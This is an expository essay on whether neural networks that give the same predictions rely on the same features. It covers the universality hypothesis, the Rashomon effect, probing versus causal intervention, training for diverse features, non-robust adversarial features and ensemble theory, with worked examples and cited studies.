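# Whether neural networks that agree in their outputs use the same features

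## What it means to agree and to use the same features

A neural network that classifies images assigns each photograph a label, such as "cat" or "toucan", based on its pixels. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the labels are right, but nobody specifies which properties of the photograph the network should use, and different properties may work equally well. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates this with two idealised networks. One has a neuron that fires when a picture contains cat ears, and the other has a neuron that fires when it contains a cat tail. Most pictures that show a cat's tail also show its ears, and pictures without cats show neither, so the two networks give nearly the same answers on an ordinary collection of photographs. Their answers differ only on odd pictures, such as a cat with its head behind a curtain or a toucan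 with a cat's tail.

Real networks rarely rely on a single feature. A network may well use both ears and tails, along with fur, whiskers and the sofa in the background, in proportions that differ from one network to the next. The example still separates two easily confused questions, whether two networks give the same answers and whether the same properties of the input produce those answers.

### Features, and what it is to use one

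A network is a chain of simpler functions, its layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as

f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

where the first layer turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the second turns that list into another, and so on through L layers. Each number in a layer's list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is that layer's representation of the input. Running N photographs through a layer of D neurons gives a table with N rows and D columns, in which a row is one photograph's representation and a column is one neuron's response to all the photographs. The last layer has one number for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest number.

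The word "feature" has two meanings in this field. An input feature is a property of the input that helps predict the answer, such as a cat's ears or its fur texture, and it exists whether or not a network has been trained. An internal feature is a neuron in the network, or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted sum of neurons), that responds to some property of the input. Researchers study directions as well as neurons because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

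A network uses a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Testing this for an input feature might mean removing the tail from a picture of a cat without changing anything else, which is hard to do cleanly. For an internal feature, it means changing the activations along one direction and running the later layers on the result. Writers disagree on whether a network must use something for it to count as a feature. For Olah and colleagues, a feature is any single number computed from the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature more narrowly, as an activation that both predicts the presence of some concept and makes a causal difference to it.

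The distinction matters because the most common tool for looking inside networks, the probe, detects whether information is present, not whether the network uses it. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the property can be decoded from those activations. A probe for tails trained on the ear network will do very well on ordinary photographs, because the ear neuron is on in nearly every picture that has a tail, even though nothing in the network responds to tails.

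In other cases the information is present but the later layers don't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers (networks that process a picture as a set of patches, or tokens) that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping in other activations at those tokens no longer affected the answer. The paper found the reverse in the middle layers, where such swaps changed the answer although probes recovered little of the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a language model answering true-or-false questions. Perturbing many of the features that a probe relied on changed the probe's verdict but not the model's behaviour, while perturbing a further set of features changed both. In humans, similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs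 a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers could decode visual categories from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised what they saw.

Testing whether a network uses a feature therefore requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), an early attempt, removes a property from a language model's representation and measures how much the model's performance on its main task suffers. But when researchers disable attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, later components partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence against use than it appears. Even a large effect shows only that a component matters, not what it does.

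### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks f and g can be the same in at least three senses. They can give the same answers on a dataset, so that f(x) = g(x) for every x in it, give the same answers on every possible input, or carry out the same internal computation. Networks that carry out the same computation give the same answers on every input, and therefore on any dataset, but neither implication holds in reverse.

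The two cat classifiers show the first gap if we describe each photograph only by whether ears and a tail are visible. The networks agree on photographs that show both or neither, which make up most of an ordinary dataset, but they always disagree when only one is visible. Klabunde and colleagues make the general point that high agreement on one set of inputs may only reflect how easy those inputs are, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

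Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must use the same input features, because whether a network uses a feature depends on how its output changes when the input changes. The networks may still compute that output in different ways. Modular addition, the task of computing (a + b) mod n, is a good test case because it has only n² possible inputs, and any two networks that have learned it perfectly give the same output for all of them. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on identical data for this task had learned quite different circuits, which are groups of internal features and the weights that connect them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, finding that the activations in the supposedly different networks have equivalent geometry and concluding that a common solution remains possible.

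Part of that dispute is about what should count as the same computation. Reordering the neurons in a layer and rewiring the connections to match makes no meaningful difference. It is less obvious that a computation should count as the same after the whole representation is rotated, and less obvious still after it is stretched along some directions. Networks can also be compared at different levels. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks implement the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge.

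No experiment on photographs can test every possible input, and none measures a network's computation directly. Each method of comparison therefore gives partial or indirect evidence about one of the three kinds of sameness.

| Comparison | What it measures | Sameness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | The share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer | Same answers, on that dataset only |
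| Representation scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) | How alike two networks' activations are on the same inputs | Internal computation, as far as activations on that dataset reveal it |
| Inverted images, which a researcher alters until one network represents them almost as it represents a target image | Whether a second network also treats the altered image like the target | Answers and representations beyond ordinary photographs |
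| Saliency maps | How much each part of an input affects the output | Which parts of the input matter, near the inputs tested |
| Stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another | Whether the joined network still works | Internal computation: whether one representation can stand in for the other |
| Matching neurons, or the items that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activations | Whether individual internal features have counterparts | Internal computation, feature by feature |
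| Theorems on identical outputs | Conditions under which equal outputs force equal internals | The step from the same answers to the same computation |

### Two starting positions

Researchers come to these comparisons with opposite expectations. The first is the universality hypothesis, and its standard statement is the third claim in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues base their case partly on the first layer of vision networks. Researchers generally accept that this layer will contain Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at particular angles, if the network is trained on natural images. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for only the first layer's features to recur across networks. Olah and colleagues had also found curve detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and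 a residual network), and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its evidence for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks, anecdotal. It also identifies the main difficulty in establishing universality, which is that neurons with highly correlated activations can detect importantly different features. Earlier work had found such correlations between neurons in different networks, but a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would also be highly correlated. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterise a feature carefully and then show that this feature, and not merely a correlated one, forms in many networks.

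Correlational evidence has since accumulated. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists findings of similar representations across random initialisations, widths, architectures and training objectives, and even between vision and language models. A stronger form of the idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, is that such similarities arise because capable networks all model the same world. Jones and co-workers proposed a narrower form in 2022, predicting convergence only among networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs.

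Statistics gives a reason to expect the opposite. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, observed that many different models often fit a dataset with about the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If a statinstician wants the best linear equation using five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many will typically come within one per cent of the lowest error. Which variables appear to matter depends on which set is chosen. Breiman also found the effect in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The regression example is the clearer analogy for features, since an equation lists its variables, but it exaggerates the effect because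 the limit of five variables forces a choice that a large network doesn't have to make.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) extended this point to full-size systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They worked on tasks in vision, medical imaging, language and health records. For each task, they trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. Stress tests do not reveal features directly, but networks that respond differently to the same change in the input cannot be using their input features in the same way.

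In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) divide the phenomenon into three parts: the existence of many good models, disagreement between those models on particular inputs, and "decision-basis multiplicity", in which models give the same prediction on different evidence. The ear and tail networks are an example of the last. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks for each setting and found that the three do not rise and fall together. Varying the starting weights, for instance, often left fewer networks near the best accuracy but more disagreement among them. They compared saliency maps to measure the basis of a decision, and they state that this supports no causal claim about what happens inside the networks.

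The two positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Breiman's regressions show that many good models exist, whereas the universality hypothesis concerns the models that training finds. The hypothesis could hold even if many good alternatives exist, as long as training seldom finds them. Results like those of D'Amour and colleagues, which come from ordinary training with a different seed, are therefore stronger evidence against it than any count of possible models. Multiplicity is also compatible with curve detectors in every vision network, since networks might learn the same early features and then rely on different combinations of them. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, consider the hypothesis unlikely to hold in a strict sense and cite Breiman as part of their reasoning.

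Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks share representations where their data, objectives and architectures overlap, and differ where these differ. If all networks were approaching one ideal representation, as the Platonic view holds, any differences between them should be noise or error. Bosch and colleagues instead expect the differences to be systematic. Their example is that most conventionally trained vision networks favour texture, whereas people go by shape.

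### What depends on the answer

Researchers often study one neural network closely in the hope of learning about others. Olah and colleagues imagine that under strong universality, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to look up the features of each new network. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important networks and hope that these stop changing every year. Barez and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safety research, where even a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to the next.

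Whether two networks use the same features also determines how much a second opinion is worth. If a dog wears a headband with cat ears, two ear networks will both classify it as a cat, and their agreement adds no evidence. An ear network and a tail network will disagree, which at least alerts the user to a problem. Combining models helps for a similar reason, since one model's mistakes can cancel another's only if the two go wrong on different inputs. Breiman describes a study of toxic chemicals in which an average over many competing four-variable models was significantly more accurate than a single one. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, describe a danger they call homogenization, in which developers who adopt the same popular components out of convenience end up with systems that behave alike. Agreement among such systems may reflect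 their shared components more than the truth of the answer.

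## How networks that read different features make the same predictions

The example of the ear network and the tail network applies to any classifier, because two features that each predict the same label well will usually occur together. Jones lists other such pairs: eyes and ears, wings and cockpits, tables and chairs. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct labels. Nothing else about the network affects the loss. If one network responds to ears and another responds to tails, but their outputs are equally good, they have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor either.

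Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this formally for a label y that is either +1 or −1. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input, such as how furry an image is, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In their simplified model of training, usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects the loss. Ears or a tail, they write, are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

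### A worked example

Let each input consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. Network A outputs the sign of x₁ and network B outputs the sign of x₂. The share of inputs on which they agree is

agreement = 1 − arccos(r)/π

To see why, we can write x₂ as r·x₁ + √(1 − r²)·z, where z is a third standard normal number, independent of x₁, and plot each input as a point with coordinates x₁ and z. The cloud of points is round, so all directions from the centre are equally likely. Each network changes its answer at a straight line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The networks disagree only in two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover 2·arccos(r) out of a full turn of 2π.

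When the correlation r between x₁ and x₂ is 0, the networks agree on half of the inputs. Agreement rises to two thirds at r = 0.5, about 86% at r = 0.9 and about 95.5% at r = 0.99. If we replace x₂ in each input with the x₂ of another randomly chosen example, x₂ varies as much as before but is no longer related to x₁. Network A's answers stay the same, half of network B's answers change, and agreement falls to 50% whatever r was. This intervention shows that network B uses x₂ and network A does not.

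Researchers apply the same operation to real models to measure permutation importance, which is how much a model's performance drops when they shuffle one feature across examples. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) used it to compare models that predict about equally well. In a set of near-optimal decision trees, most models gave the feature "priors" an importance close to either zero or one. In a mixed set of boosted trees, neural networks and single trees, most gave it an importance between 0.25 and 0.6. Equally good models can therefore rely on a feature to very different degrees, and the all-or-nothing pattern of networks A and B looks more typical of small trees than of larger models.

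Suppose the correct label in this example is the sign of x₁ + x₂. At r = 0.9, networks A and B are then each right on 92.8% of inputs. They are never both wrong on the same input, because when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, their sum has that sign too. By symmetry, A and B have equal losses, so they cannot be told apart by their loss. A third network that uses both features, by adding them, is right on every input and has a lower loss than either.

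Two networks can agree on most examples even if the features they read are related only through the label. Suppose that half of all examples have each of two labels, that each of two yes-or-no features matches the label 95% of the time, and that their mismatches are independent once the label is known. A network that reads one feature and a network that reads the other are both right on 0.95² = 90.25% of examples and both wrong on 0.05² = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

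In this case, reading both features doesn't improve accuracy. When the features conflict, each is equally likely to be right, so the best possible accuracy is still 95%. But cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls from about 0.199 to 0.083, because it is lower for a network that is confident when the features agree and unsure when they conflict. With three such features, a majority vote would also raise accuracy, to 99.3%. Ordinary training therefore somewhat favors combining features, even where doing so doesn't improve test accuracy.

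### Directions in which the data do not vary

In the examples above, the two networks sometimes disagree on the data. They can also agree on every single example and still use different features. Take a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_Dx_D of the D numbers in the input. Suppose there is a list of weights v for which v·x = 0 on every input in the dataset. Then for any number c,

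(w + c·v)·x = w·x + c·(v·x) = w·x

so adding any amount of v to the weights leaves every output on the data unchanged. If v·x is constant but not zero, a matching change to the network's constant term has the same result. Such a v is a direction in which the data do not vary, or a null direction.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, which is the limit of the worked example as r reaches 1. Then v = (−1, 1) is a null direction. A network with weights (1, 0) reads only x₁. Adding v to those weights gives (0, 1), which reads only x₂, and adding half of v gives (½, ½), which uses both equally. Adding v twice gives (−1, 2), which counts x₁ against the answer it predicts. All four networks produce the same outputs on every example in the dataset. Similar sign reversals occur in practice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Brunet and colleagues in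 which models with nearly identical accuracy gave explanations with opposite signs for the same feature.

At r = 0.9, any change to the weights affects the outputs, but moving weight from x₁ to x₂ changes most of them only slightly. This is because the difference x₂ − x₁ has a variance of 0.2, while the sum has a variance of 3.8.

The argument extends to deep networks because their first layer also computes weighted sums of the input. Adding a null direction to the weights of any first-layer neuron leaves that neuron's response to the data unchanged, so the later layers receive the same numbers as before. Null directions always exist when a dataset has fewer examples than there are numbers in each input. They also exist whenever a pixel never changes, as in the black corners of handwritten digit images.

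Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) met this problem in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* when they tried to train image networks to respond to different things. The networks could satisfy the requirement trivially, without losing training accuracy, by giving enormous weight to pixels that never vary. They could also divide the image between them and read alternate pixels. Networks of either kind use different features by the strict definition, since changing a corner pixel would change one network's output and not the other's. But that difference matters little if no realistic image has a bright pixel in that corner. The difference between reading ears and reading tails matters more, because cats with hidden heads do exist. The algebra is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of inputs outside the dataset.

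### Pushing a network from one rule to another

Even when two solutions exist on paper, training may not be able to reach both. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested this with a dataset that had two equally good rules. The images were five by five pixels, in four colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels were the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In class 2, neither was true. A network could classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only the top row. Ordinary training consistently produced the corner rule from different random starting weights.

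To obtain the other rule, they added a penalty based on the input gradient, a list of numbers giving how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. The researcher marks the parts that the network should not use, and training then minimises

errors on the labels + λ · (squared gradients at the marked parts)

along with a small standard penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how much the marks count. With the corners marked, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took marks on roughly 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, though 50 were enough if every batch of training images included some marked ones. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of the two rules.

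The method can also find alternative rules that nobody has specified. After training one network, Ross and colleagues marked the parts of each image where its gradient was largest, trained a new network with a penalty for using those parts, and repeated the process. On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, as expected with only two rules available. However, they warn that the third network's accuracy is hard to interpret because that stage needed a very strong penalty.

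They then planted shortcuts in real data. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit had a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. A network that read only the squares would have scored about 10% on the test, so this one had also learned something about the shapes of the digits. On digits without squares, the same design reached 98% in training and 96% in testing. Penalising the network for relying on the squares brought test accuracy back to that level. The automatic method did the same after one repetition, without anyone pointing out the squares.

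A second dataset combined flower measurements with medical records of tumours so that either half of the input predicted the class. An ordinary network averaged 92% test accuracy, which dropped to 81% when the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test data. Networks trained with a penalty for relying on those measurements were almost as accurate without them. This is stronger evidence than gradients alone, because removing the measurements directly tests whether a network uses them.

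### Training several networks to differ

The automatic method fails if the first network already uses every available feature, leaving none for the next. Ross and colleagues (2018) therefore trained all the networks at once and, for each pair, added a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, in which case the small input change with the largest effect on one network has no effect on the other. Ross and colleagues call such networks locally independent.

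One test used inputs of eight numbers and four rules, each of which depended on its own pair of numbers. The training data contained only examples on which all four rules gave the same answer. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, reached 99% accuracy in training but 70%, 75%, 61% and 49% on four test sets that each followed one of the rules, so it had learned a blend that matched none of them well. Decision trees and ordinary neural networks also learned blends. Four neural networks trained with the penalty each learned a function very close to a different one of the rules.

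Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, used real data to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to be independent. On a dataset of mushrooms, both kinds had an AUC of 1.0. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average squared cosine between the networks' gradients was 0.9 for the ordinary networks and 0 for the independent ones.

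Those gradients alone would be weak evidence, because the mushroom data code categories as zeros and ones, so a tiny change to a value does not correspond to any real mushroom. A more informative test trained the networks on the half of the examples nearest the centre of the data and tested them on the other half. The errors of the ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.9, and those of the independent networks 0.3. Combining the independent networks also gave a higher AUC, 0.96 against 0.92. The networks therefore responded differently to real mushrooms, but mostly to those unlike the mushrooms in their training data.

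The most natural example of co-occurring features came from hospital records. Ross and colleagues trained networks to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from vital signs, laboratory results and basic demographics. On the full set of more than a million records, ordinary and independent networks both had an AUC of 0.750, but their average squared cosines were 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. Urea nitrogen and creatinine, two of the blood measurements, both rise when the kidneys fail, so a network could use either to detect kidney failure. In the ordinary networks, high urea nitrogen raised the predicted risk of death but high creatinine slightly lowered it, which confused the clinicians who reviewed them. In one of the independent networks, high creatinine raised the predicted risk, and the other main predictors were more or less divided between the networks.

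### Training on only some of an image's features

The penalties change how a network trains. Ilyas and colleagues instead kept training ordinary and changed the images. They were studying adversarial examples, images with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give a wrong answer. They proposed that such changes work by altering real but fragile features. A robust feature, in their terms, still predicts the label after the worst small change an adversary could make:

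E[min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For a network that only has to get the labels right, either kind will do.

To build a training set from robust features, they started with a robust network, one they had trained on adversarially altered images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the robust network's representations of the two images, in the layer before the output, nearly matched. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Because they chose the unrelated image without regard to that label, whatever remained of it should not help predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set of images and tested them on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard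 dataset with ten classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy under small adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Images rebuilt through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Images rebuilt through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% |

The networks trained on the two rebuilt sets classify 85.40% and 87.68% of the ordinary test images correctly, so they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 73% of them (85.40 + 87.68 − 100 = 73.08). Yet small changes to the images, designed against each network, make one network wrong about half the time and the other almost always, so the two cannot be using the input in the same way.

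The images rebuilt through an ordinary network may still contain some robust features, because ordinary networks use those too. A stricter test isolates non-robust features by giving images the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues made a small adversarial change to each training image so that an ordinary network classified it as the next class in the list, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, every image has the wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see would give the wrong class for every normal photograph. A new network trained on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and only 16.2% of its answers matched the shifted labels. When the false labels were random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a nine-class version of the ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones. Features that people cannot see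 are therefore enough for fairly good classification, even when the visible ones point to the wrong class.

Critics have questioned how separate these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This is a harder test than classifying the original photographs.

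Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on wrongly labelled images like those above. They then tested them on images rebuilt through robust networks, in which only robust features should help. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with random false labels scored 21% to 23%, though some of that accuracy could come from visible features that were still slightly correlated with the false labels. Networks trained with shifted labels, for which visible features should lower the score, still reached 11% to 14%.

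The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, but on the nine-class photographs the networks trained with shifted labels scored 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected by chance. Springer and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that the two kinds of feature overlap. For example, one network might respond to the fine detail of a cat's whiskers and another to its whole face. These are different features, but they differ less than ears and tails do because they belong to the same part of the animal.

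### Recent attempts to train for diversity

Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, applied the idea to gene activity in breast tumours. They trained ten ordinary networks to identify cancer subtypes and ranked the genes in each by the size of their input weights. The ten lists of the top 25 genes contained only 65 different genes, and nine genes were on every list. They then trained three more networks in sequence, penalising each for ranking earlier models' top genes highly. The three new lists did not overlap, so they contained 75 different genes. Their networks' test accuracies were 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, compared with an average of 80.4% for the ordinary networks.

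Chak and Anderson conclude that the new lists were "entirely disjoint" from those of the ordinary networks, but 26 of the 75 genes had appeared on at least one ordinary list. The penalty and the ranking also use only input weights, so they can miss a gene that has a small input weight but is amplified by later layers. They did not shuffle the genes to see whether the predictions changed. The third network also did far worse on a term in its loss that rewards using few genes, so it may have relied a little on each of many genes. The evidence that the networks were equally accurate is strong, but the claim that they used different genes needs a more direct test.

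Features would be easier to compare cleanly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then choose a label from those concepts alone. Researchers can therefore list the concepts that each final decision draws on. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a way to collect such models whose label accuracy and concept accuracy are both within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's. It then compares how important each concept is to each model.

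Deliberately training networks to differ has had mixed results. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of networks with several kinds of diversity penalty. One penalty lowered the CKA score between members, which discourages networks from treating the same examples as alike. For image classifiers, linear probes trained on the combined representations of these groups did substantially better on unfamiliar data than probes trained on groups that differed only in their random starting points. A second method, which restricted how the weights could change during training, gave no improvement over different starting points alone.

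For language models, Yunis found no version of the CKA penalty that made groups of networks better than random groups at predicting unfamiliar text. Penalising networks for making similar predictions did not help, and neither did giving extra weight to words that earlier networks got wrong. We cannot tell from these results whether the language models used the same features, because they only concern the quality of predictions. The penalties may have failed to make the networks differ, or the differences may not have improved predictions.

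### From possible to common

Like Breiman's regressions, these experiments show that good alternatives exist, but not how often ordinary training finds them. Rules with equal loss are not necessarily equally likely to be learned. On the coloured images, the corner rule and the top-row rule had equal loss, yet training always produced the corner rule. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may take more examples to learn, because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four, one for each colour.

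Several of these studies trained ordinary networks for comparison, and those networks resembled one another. In the 2019 work by Ross and colleagues, ordinary networks with different starting weights were essentially identical on simple two-dimensional problems, even in regions where the training data left the answer open. The ten ordinary gene networks shared nine of their top genes. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), several small classifiers share one fixed network. Ordinary training can lead them to similar decisions even when their weights differ, so the study adds an objective that rewards disagreement on unfamiliar data. This is weaker evidence about separate networks because the classifiers all receive the same representation.

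Ilyas and colleagues expect ordinary networks to share features, including non-robust ones. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. To check, they trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern fits the view that networks rely on the same non-robust features to different degrees.

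These results don't establish that networks generally use the same features, because most of the comparison networks were small and many differed only in their starting weights. The finding that ordinary networks blend the available features also doesn't mean that they all learn the same blend. In the worked example, suppose one network outputs the sign of 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and another outputs the sign of 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. At r = 0.9 they agree on about 94% of inputs, compared with 86% for networks that read one feature each. After the same random replacement of x₂, they agree on about 76%. Networks that weight the same features differently can therefore agree more often on ordinary data than networks that share no features, and still disagree on many inputs once the features are uncorrelated.

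## Which features ordinary training produces

One feature can be easier for a network to learn than another that predicts the label equally well. If the same features are easy for all networks to learn, separately trained networks should end up using the same ones, even when the data would allow others. But the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the training method could each lead a network to a different feature. Experiments have found some effects that lead networks to the same features and others that lead them to different ones.

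### The preference for easy features

This preference is hard to study with photographs because nobody knows exactly how well each property of a photograph predicts its label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) therefore generated their own images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. This let them decide how well each property predicted the label. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and measured how well linear probes could decode each property from the upper layers.

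Before training, the probes decoded all three properties better than chance, with colour the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to name one property while the other two varied independently of it. The property they were trained to name became easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to decode but did not disappear.

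In the most relevant experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, as they would if every triangle were red and every red object were a triangle. A network could therefore use either property or both. In both architectures, one property always became much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture, as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, the less decodable property was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label.

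Another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments tested which features a network uses, not just which ones a probe can decode. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires at least two layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure how much a network used one feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature carried no information. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one. The networks were small and trained on 256 examples, and more data might have made them rely more on the hard feature.

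Easy features also led to more similar representations. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by RSA, which correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs. Pairs trained to name shapes scored 0.624 on average, pairs trained to name textures scored 0.408, and untrained pairs scored 0.619. Learning the harder texture task therefore made networks less similar. The texture networks must still have used the same input feature, because only texture predicted their labels, but they presumably computed it in different ways. So a low similarity score is poor evidence that two networks use different input features.

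### When several features are equally easy

A preference for easy features does not determine which of several equally easy features a network learns. A car, for example, has headlights, wheels and windows, and any of them may be enough to identify it. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes that many datasets have this structure, which it calls multi-view, and that the random starting weights determine which feature a network learns.

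Their theory addresses why an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, can be more accurate than its members. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ten ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average test accuracy of 71.7%, while their ensemble reached 76.9%. Each network had learned its training images almost perfectly, and their test accuracies were nearly identical, so the gain did not come just from compensating for a few failed runs.

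The simplest version of the theory has two classes with two features each: v₁ and v₂ for the first class, v₃ and v₄ for the second. In 80% of the images of a class, both of its features appear at full strength. Another 10% contain only the first feature, and the last 10% only the second. Every image also contains a faint trace of one feature from the other class, in the way that a car's headlight can resemble a cat's eye. Training on the first class then goes as follows:

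1. The network quickly learns one of the two features, say v₁. Which one it learns depends on the starting weights, and each has a probability of one half.
2. The network now classifies 90% of the training images in this class correctly: the 80% with both features and the 10% with only v₁. Once it does so by a wide margin, these images have almost no further effect on the weights.
3. The remaining 10% contain only v₂, and they are too few to teach the network that feature. It memorises them instead, using the random noise in each image.

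The network classifies 100% of the training images correctly but only 90% of new ones, because memorising noise does not help with new images. A second network that learns v₂ instead of v₁ has the same accuracy. On new images of this class, both networks are right 80% of the time and exactly one is right the other 20%. If both learn v₁, they fail on the same 10%. The chance that all ten networks in an ensemble learn the same one of a class's two features is only 1 in 512, so the ensemble almost always has both available.

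Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and many classes. With high probability, a single network's error rate is close to μ/2, where μ depends on the data, while a large enough ensemble's is at most μ/100. The proof assumes that a class's two features are interchangeable, so chance determines which one a network learns. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that if one feature were easier to learn, most networks would use it.

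The theory also explains why a single network can learn features from an ensemble that it did not learn from the labels. In knowledge distillation, a new network learns to reproduce the ensemble's scores for every class. If an image of the first class contains a trace of v₃, the ensemble gives it a small score for the second class. A network that has learned only v₄ would not, so it has to learn v₃ to match the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, single ResNet-28-2 networks averaged 76.4% accuracy, the ensemble reached 81.1%, and a network distilled from it reached 79.0%. An ensemble of ten distilled networks reached 80.4%, slightly less than the original ensemble. This fits the idea that each distilled network had already learned most of the available features.

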